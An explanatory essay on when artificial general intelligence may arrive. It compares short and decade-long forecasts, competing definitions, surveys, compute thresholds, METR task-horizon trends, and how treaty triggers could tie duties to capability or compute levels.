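# When will artificial general intelligence arrive? The dispute between two-to-three-year and ten-year forecasts, and what it means for treaty triggers

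## What an AGI forecast says and what a treaty trigger does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as writing, analysis, programming and planning. Definitions differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, defines AGI as AI that does this for "all or almost all cognitive tasks", while other writers require only most economically valuable work. Superintelligence, a more distant milestone, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when either will arrive, and published forecasts differ widely.

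When AGI will arrive affects when governments should act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is harder for an international agreement, because several governments must settle the terms together, often years ahead, and cannot easily rewrite them. Several groups have drafted different kinds of agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems. Comparing them requires knowing what an AGI forecast means and how a treaty can tie its duties to events as well as to dates.

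### A timeline is a spread of probability

In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. In conversation, people usually give a single year, but a careful forecaster assigns a probability to each year and to the possibility that the milestone never comes. The table gives made-up numbers for two imaginary forecasters, A and B. Year 1 is the next twelve months.

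| Year | A: chance of arrival in that year | A: running total | B: chance of arrival in that year | B: running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 24% | 32% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 20% | 52% | 6% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 64% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 8% | 72% | 6% | 24% |
| 6 | 5% | 77% | 6% | 30% |
| 7 | 4% | 81% | 6% | 36% |
| 8 | 3% | 84% | 5% | 41% |
| 9 | 2% | 86% | 5% | 46% |
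| 10 | 2% | 88% | 5% | 51% |
| Later or never | 12% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

The 10% year is the year in which the running total passes 10%, which is year 2 for A and year 3 for B. The median is the year in which it passes 50%, which is year 3 for A and year 10 for B. The chance of arrival within three years is the running total for year 3, which is 52% for A and 12% for B. A has a short forecast, meaning a median about two or three years away, while B has a decade forecast, meaning a median about ten years away or more.

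The two forecasts overlap, though a newspaper would probably report them as a quarrel between "three years" and "ten years". Both forecasters think AGI within three years is possible, and B's one chance in eight is not small. A gives a 12% chance to AGI taking more than ten years or never arriving. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning without a known date, attributes much of the public disagreement to emphasis: some people stress that the world could change within a few years, because the consequences would be so large, and others stress that a later date is more likely. B could consistently say both.

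The medians in the table are seven years apart, but the 10% years are only one year apart. Someone who wants rules in force while it is still 90% likely that AGI has not arrived therefore faces nearly the same deadline whichever forecaster is right. Comparing only the medians hides this. The 10% years can easily be this close when the distributions are broad, but they aren't always. A forecaster who felt sure that AGI needs at least eight more years would have a much later 10% year.

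Single years also mislead readers about when a forecast has failed. A's most likely year is year 2, yet A thinks it 68% likely that year 2 will end without AGI. Forethought points out that when a forecaster offers a year as a median, most listeners take it as the date after which they may complain that nothing has happened. If year 3 ended without AGI, a reader who began by trusting A and B equally should favour B by about 65% to 35%, because A gave that outcome 48% and B gave it 88%. That is a real shift but far from a refutation of A. If A changed no other belief, A's median would in that case become year 6. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that even a very short summary give two points on the distribution. If those points were the years by which each forecaster thinks AGI is 20% and 80% likely, A's summary would be "year 2 to year 7", and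 B's would run from year 5 to a year beyond the end of the table.

### Three events with one name

A distribution over dates also needs a defined event, and people call at least three different events "AGI". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate them as stages. The first is capability, when a system that can do the work exists, most likely inside the company that built it. The second is use, when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is economic change, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

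Suppose a company's AI system matches good accountants in private tests one spring. Firms adopt it over the following years, as regulators, insurers and clients come to accept it, and the number of working accountants starts to change some time after that. Three people could date "AI that can do accountancy" to three different years and all be right. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast the capability, while economists usually forecast the economic change, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may not disagree.

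Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the laboratory into ordinary use. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The gap includes time for release, regulation and training for particular jobs. Its length is disputed, and a forecaster's view of it can move an economic forecast by decades without changing the capability forecast.

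The stages matter for rules as well as for forecasts. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before anyone sells it, and to base labour policy on observed economic effects. A treaty to prevent a disaster that could start in a laboratory must take effect before AI's impact appears in employment statistics. But capability is hard to establish. A benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) measures performance on narrow tasks, and tests may not clearly reveal the broad real-world abilities that cause most concern.

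The concept of AGI is also vague. Forethought compares it to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain. From the valley, "in the cloud" and "above the cloud" are useful ideas for planning the hike, but on the way up the haze thickens gradually, and nobody can name the step at which they entered it. Forecasters can tolerate this vagueness. It is harder for treaty drafters, because the parties will argue about whether their duties have begun in exactly the cases where it is unclear whether a system counts as AGI. Drafters therefore need to measure something narrower than "AGI".

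### Training compute and effective compute

One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it on specialised chips, which adjust its internal numbers a little at each step. Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating point operations.

FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats the pair as a stock and a flow, like the water in a bath and the rate at which the tap fills it. A machine that runs at a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Ten thousand such machines, working together without loss, would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under twelve days. Specialists also confuse the two terms, as in a footnote by Sarma and colleagues that describes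 training compute as operations per second. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, but in a treaty it would limit how fast a data centre may run without limiting how much computation may go into one model.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in ability because methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Effective compute includes this gain by measuring how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods. If a company uses ten times as much compute as before, and its new methods need only a third as much for a given result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of this kind at the AI company OpenAI, in *Measuring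 the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. The 25-fold figure came from a single image-recognition task, and they called this part of their paper speculative.

The difference matters for treaties because a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which rules apply, loosens as methods improve if it is set in raw FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model trained just under an unchanged threshold after two years would perform like one trained with eight times as much compute at the start. Their uncertainty range of five to 14 months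 gives a factor of about three to 28.

A treaty could set its line in effective compute instead, but the gain from better methods depends on the scale of training and on which older model serves as the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models using the LSTM, an older kind of network, and the transformer, which largely replaced it. The transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Treaty parties would have to agree on a baseline, and each choice would put the line in a different place. Raw FLOP is a cruder measure, but two engineers with the same records should come to roughly the same count.

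### The four parts of a trigger

A treaty trigger is a condition in an agreement that brings stated duties into force once someone judges that it has been met. It is one form of what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments", and several AI companies have put others in their own safety policies.

A treaty trigger specifies a quantity to observe, the level that counts, who decides whether that level has been reached, and what then follows. A hypothetical clause might say that if an AI system completes, unaided, 80% of a fixed set of research tasks that would each take a skilled engineer a month, and two thirds of an inspection panel certify the result, then every party must suspend all training runs above 10^26 FLOP within thirty days. The quantity here is a score on a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specified thing, and the level is 80%.

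Drafters can easily spend all their effort on the quantity and the level, and neglect the panel and the consequence. Without the panel, each government would judge its own companies and have an incentive to find that they had scored just below the level. Without a stated consequence, the parties would begin to negotiate a response only after learning that the level had been reached. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, without any single milestone bringing a dramatic change of policy.

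They therefore want governments to use such indicators for continuing assessment and not as automatic trip wires, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. This is sound advice for one government, which can change its own policy when it likes. It is less convincing for a treaty among rivals, because a party that is free to choose its response is also free to do nothing. The threshold is hard to specify in either case, which is a reason to give the deciding body some room for judgement.

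European law already contains a trigger of this kind, though in a statute rather than a treaty. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, above which developers of general-purpose models take on extra duties about systemic risk. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, puts the model's training compute at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 175 times below the threshold, and the developers concluded that the extra duties did not apply to them. They based the calculation on the speed their chips actually reached in each main phase of training, which was 21% of the theoretical peak in the longest phase, and added a separate figure for the final adjustments. With a margin that wide, anyone is unlikely to dispute the result. Close to the threshold, it would matter a good deal that the developer did the calculation and that an outsider could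 not repeat it without the company's records of chip hours and speeds. Sarma and colleagues argue that inputs may be easier to observe than abilities, but that they do not determine what a model can do, that thresholds based on them tempt developers to stop just short, and that companies often keep the relevant facts secret.

Many treaty duties need no trigger. An immediate duty, such as a ban on selling certain chips to countries outside the agreement, binds a state as soon as it signs or, more often, ratifies. A dated duty begins on a fixed day, such as a requirement to register every large data centre by 1 January 2029. The suspension in the invented clause is a conditional duty, so it may never begin. One agreement can contain all three kinds. A conditional duty usually needs an immediate one as well, because a panel can certify a test result only if inspectors already have the right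 to run the test.

Timing matters for all three kinds of treaty duty. An immediate duty burdens its parties every year before the danger is real, and a dated duty takes effect too late if the danger arrives first. A conditional duty does not depend on a forecast date, but it works only if the parties can act within the lead time, which is the interval between the trigger and the danger it is meant to prevent.

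## Who expects AGI when, and how much of the gap is definition

How much lead time a treaty's drafters plan for depends partly on whose forecast they believe, and as of late 2026 the forecasts vary widely. Two well-known computer scientists hold that AGI had already arrived by 2023. The president of OpenAI dates its arrival to about September 2026. The head of Google DeepMind expects it in 2028 or 2029, and the median member of a large expert panel expects it around 2050, if it comes this century. They don't all define AGI the same way, which explains most of the disagreement over whether it is already here but much less of the gap between 2029 and 2050.

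### Two to three years

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that he now expects AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "updating nearer and nearer". He had said five to ten years in January and, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), four years or less in May.

Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Under this strict definition, an AI would have to produce important conjectures of its own, not just prove other people's.

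Hassabis proposed the "Einstein test" to check this. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. In an earlier interview with the journalist Kantrowitz, Hassabis made a similar point about the board game Go, which AI plays at world-champion level but might never have invented. The test would be hard to run well. Developers would have to keep every later text out of the training data, and people had written far less by 1911 than current models are trained on, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. Almost every person would fail the test too, and a system that failed could still do most people's jobs.

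In January Hassabis thought AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". He named the ability to learn from a few examples, keep learning after training, remember over long periods, and reason and plan better. He listed several of the same gaps in April, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). If he still sees these gaps, his October forecast depends on researchers closing them by 2029.

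Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026) considers it likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as developers use more computing power for training. Read literally, the forecast points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but Amodei doesn't say there how likely the scaling laws are to hold. He was more specific at Davos, where, according to Kahn, he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. In a September interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called the pace of development a "warning sign" and said "We need to slow down."

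People often cite the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of short forecasts. In 2023, both estimated that AI would surpass people in five to twenty years, or between 2028 and 2043. That range includes Hassabis's date and many ten-year forecasts. Because the estimates predate three years of rapid progress, they are weak evidence of what either of them thinks now.

### Already here

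On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Constantin quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to judge for themselves (*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

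*OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken very differently a few days earlier, telling a podcast that AGI was a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term". *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) also reports the remark. The two executives contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because both treat the term as vague and neither named a test that would settle the matter.

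OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Elsewhere the company has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Brockman's evidence was Astra's skill at operating a computer and its high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares how well AI systems and people handle unfamiliar problems. Neither shows that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Information Age reports that the foundation behind the benchmark saw meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", though Nvidia is a major partner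 of OpenAI.

A more principled case for saying that AGI is here predates Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that this argument depends on separating generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, AI became general years ago, and people are now waiting for it to become highly skilled.

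Others who have worked on AGI for decades disagree about what counts as AGI. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A treaty drafter can learn little from this argument, because Goertzel and Brockman could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

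### About a decade, or by another route

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, which is stricter than the charter's definition, where the word is "most". The forecast is more than a year old and predates the models of 2026, so it may not be Karpathy's view today.

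Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, usually appears on the same side of the debate, but he objects more to the method than to the date. According to Kahn, LeCun argued at Davos that developers will never reach human-level intelligence by training large language models, because these systems cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build systems that learn to make such predictions from video. The date that Sarma and colleagues give for him comes from 2024, when he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer. The early end of that range is close to what Hassabis says now. AGI could still arrive early if LeCun is right about language models, provided his own company succeeds quickly.

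The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among the people most doubtful that deep learning, the technique behind all current leading models, can reach AGI. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. The bet is a weaker claim than a ten-year forecast, because someone who expected AGI in 2031 could take the same side.

### Panels, crowds and surveys

Individual forecasts come from people with unusual views, unusual access or something to sell, so it helps to compare them with group forecasts. The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled AI experts and superforecasters from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

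The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against professionals' performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would first exist, so the forecasts include whatever time the experts take to be convinced.

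The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047. News reports tend to leave out the assumption. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% to remove it gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their median date without the assumption is between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

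The same experts expect AI to matter a great deal before then. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would have changed human society at least as much as agriculture did. Their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A few high answers can pull an average above the median, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the panel evidently does not think AI has to meet this definition of AGI before it transforms society, so a government that waited for this kind of AGI could act late.

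Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gives a much earlier date. In late July 2026 its forecast date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. Five months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its users had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Metaculus requires a single unified system to meet four conditions. It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to expose the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question, specifies that participants may also exchange images and audio files. The system must also have enough skill with robotics to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and must score highly on a test of knowledge across many subjects and on a set of programming problems. 80,000 Hours objects that these conditions are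 both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the model car condition could remain unmet long after AI can do office work. But the conditions don't require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The largest survey of researchers is older, from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median answer was 2047 when they were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 when they were asked about every occupation.

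An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to defend. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment time, but the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may have imagined jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep even if machines did every task better, or may not have thought carefully. Another answer supports the second explanation. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, even though the median date for every task was only four years later and a machine that can do every task can do that job too. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind, and the wording of the question helped produce the one they gave. The survey is good evidence that researchers in 2023 took AGI seriously, but not that it will arrive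 in any particular year.

### One history, four dates

The table below shows a hypothetical course of AI development, with invented dates. The last column gives the definition of AGI that each event would satisfy.

| Year | What happens | Definition satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | A company's private system does most paid computer work better than people do, with little supervision. Long jobs cost twenty times a human wage. | OpenAI's charter, if "work" means computer work |
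| 2033 | Anyone can buy the system for less than five times the cost of human labour, and it masters the last desk job that had defeated it. | The Forecasting Research Institute's |
| 2036 | A model that has learned only from texts written up to 1911 derives general relativity. | Hassabis's, by the Einstein test |
| 2045 | Robots nurse patients and mend pipes better and more cheaply than people do. | "Every task", from the 2023 survey |

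Four people who watched all this happen, and agreed about every event, would date AGI's arrival as much as 17 years apart. Someone who shared Norvig's view would say it had come in 2023, which would widen the spread by another five years. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

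However, the size of the spread depends on the spacing between the four events, and that spacing is made up. If AI greatly speeds up research, all four could happen within two years. The table shows that definitions could account for a gap of 17 years, but not whether they account for the real one.

If definitions explained the gap, people with stricter definitions would tend to give later dates. Hassabis requires more cognitive ability than the Forecasting Research Institute does, yet his date is about twenty years earlier than its panel's. A system could outdo nine in ten accountants, lawyers and programmers, as the institute requires, without being able to discover relativity, as Hassabis requires. The institute also requires things he does not mention, including a moderate price, a product on sale and agreement by a majority of the panel. Allowing a generous five years for those still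 leaves about fifteen, which are harder to attribute to definitions because his standard for creativity is stricter.

Brockman's disagreement with Walsh is mostly about words by comparison, since they can examine the same model, so a better definition would help. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition that scores AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability, such as reasoning and memory. By their measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. A score like this would shift the argument from whether a model is AGI to how close it is, though people could still dispute the choice of the ten areas.

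### What remains when the definition is fixed

Three groups of forecasters have estimated when AGI will arrive using Metaculus's definition, and 80,000 Hours lists the year by which each gave it a 25% chance. A panel of 33 superforecasters said about 2047 when researchers polled them in 2022. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters with a stronger interest in AI, said about 2029 in 2023. Metaculus users said 2027 in January 2025. ChatGPT appeared between the first two forecasts and led many people to shorten their estimates, so part of the gap comes from what forecasters had seen by then. The groups also attract different people, and Samotsvety and Metaculus may both draw those who already believe that AI is a big deal. But since all three groups used the same definition, it cannot explain any of the 18 years between the superforecaster panel's estimate and Samotsvety's.

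Sarma and colleagues judge, from a broad reading of the field, that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. They do not put a number on how often this happens. Their judgement fits what happened at Davos, where Hassabis and Amodei, who both run leading AI companies and see unreleased models, shared a stage and gave dates several years apart.

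Sarma and colleagues explain such differences by sorting forecasters into three types. "Scaling maximalists" expect much more computing power, small improvements to present methods, and AI that helps with research to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues cite Amodei as their example, and the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is the most detailed account of the position. "Paradigm shift advocates", such as LeCun and Marcus, think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs substantial new ideas. Some expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s and others in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" doubt that capable AI will change the economy quickly, and many expect the large effects in the 2040s or later.

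The scheme is more useful for sorting arguments than for predicting dates. Economic scepticism concerns diffusion, so an economic sceptic can also hold one of the other two views. Hassabis is also hard to classify. In January he said that AGI needed new breakthroughs, which makes him a paradigm shift advocate, but in October he gave a date that a scaling maximalist would give. A forecaster who thinks breakthroughs are needed may still expect them soon.

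### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether models will keep improving as developers add computing power and data. Those who expect continued improvement point out that scaling laws have held while training runs grew by several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason in principle for the laws to fail at any particular size. They also think AI-written data can make up for a shortage of human writing. Their opponents expect returns to shrink. Amodei's forecast depends on the answer more than any other described here. Each new generation of models tests the question directly, so evidence should arrive within a year or two.

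Scaling could continue without producing AGI, because a model can get steadily better at predicting text, which is what the scaling laws measure, without learning to remember last month's work or form a new theory. Forecasters who think these abilities will come from larger models and modest changes in training give early dates. Those who think they require a different kind of system, as LeCun does, have no trend to extrapolate, because nobody can predict when researchers will make the necessary discoveries. This uncertainty is a good reason to assign probability to a wide range of dates, and to doubt a confident forecast of ten years as much as a confident forecast of two.

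Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. If the speedup is large, researchers might find the missing ideas sooner than they could without AI, so even someone who shares LeCun's doubts about language models could expect AGI early. Using AI systems as extra researchers will help less if the slow part of research is running large experiments.

The speed of diffusion strongly affects economic forecasts. It has a smaller effect on the Forecasting Research Institute's date, through the requirements on price and sale, and almost none on Hassabis's, because a laboratory could run the Einstein test on a system it never sold.

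## The argument from trends in task length and computing power

The best-known argument for a short forecast starts from a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which shows that the length of software tasks leading models can complete has risen steeply since 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wrote in 2025 that many people first encounter the case for AI's importance through this benchmark.

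The argument has three premises. The first is that the length of task AI can complete has doubled at a steady or quickening rate. The second is that the supply of chips, money, electricity and data behind this growth will keep increasing for long enough to reach AGI. The third is that an AI system able to complete tasks of a certain length, perhaps a year of skilled work, would be AGI or very close to it. If all three are true, forecasters can calculate the date of AGI by extending the trend to that length.

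### How METR measures a task time horizon

An AI's task time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can check the answer. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

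Next, the AI attempts every task six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each task length. The curve is logistic, which means that it is close to 100% for very short tasks, falls through the middle lengths and flattens out near zero for very long ones. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the chance is 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which p is 80%. For an imaginary model with h = 40 hours and k = 0.86, the 80% horizon is 8 hours.

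People often misread the result. A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. When METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

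### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put the 50% horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes, and found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They wrote that if the results carried over to real software work, within five years AI would automate many tasks that take a person a month.

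METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table gives some of the measurements. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

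| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
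| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. They include much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. METR's headline figures are 50% horizons, so the calculations below treat the working week as a 50% horizon.

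The evidence for fast growth is therefore good, and growth since 2024 has clearly been faster than the average since 2019. It is less clear whether growth is still accelerating. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. The two figures are based on different tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that growth has slowed, but it also doesn't support forecasts that depend on each doubling taking less time than the last.

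Two outsiders have checked the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

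Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes far more improvement. Leading models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 reflects this unevenness in the scale. The unevenness can't explain the growth since then, which was all above that range. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from two hours to about 12 in ten months, doubling roughly every four months.

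### Too few long tasks

That last estimate is uncertain. The doubling time since o3 was about seven months if Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its error range, and about two months if it was at the top. The range is wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task was longer than 30 hours. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

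In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. It therefore relied on judgement, concluding that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Sarma and colleagues observe a similar problem with leading benchmarks, which often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the maximum.

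The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added partly answer the objection, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying several engineers to spend a month each on the same problem is expensive. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of two at every length, a forecast moves by only one doubling. An error that grows with length matters more because it also distorts the doubling time. Suppose METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks and twice too high for week-long ones. The measured increase from one hour to a week would then really be an increase from one hour to half a week, or 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.4 months. Errors of this size make the date less precise, but they don't turn a short forecast into a decade forecast.

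### Chips, money, power and data

The trend can continue only if developers keep getting more inputs, including computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

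Individual sites have grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Bigger sites let developers train more capable models. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value, because they follow from hardware economics and investors' own money.

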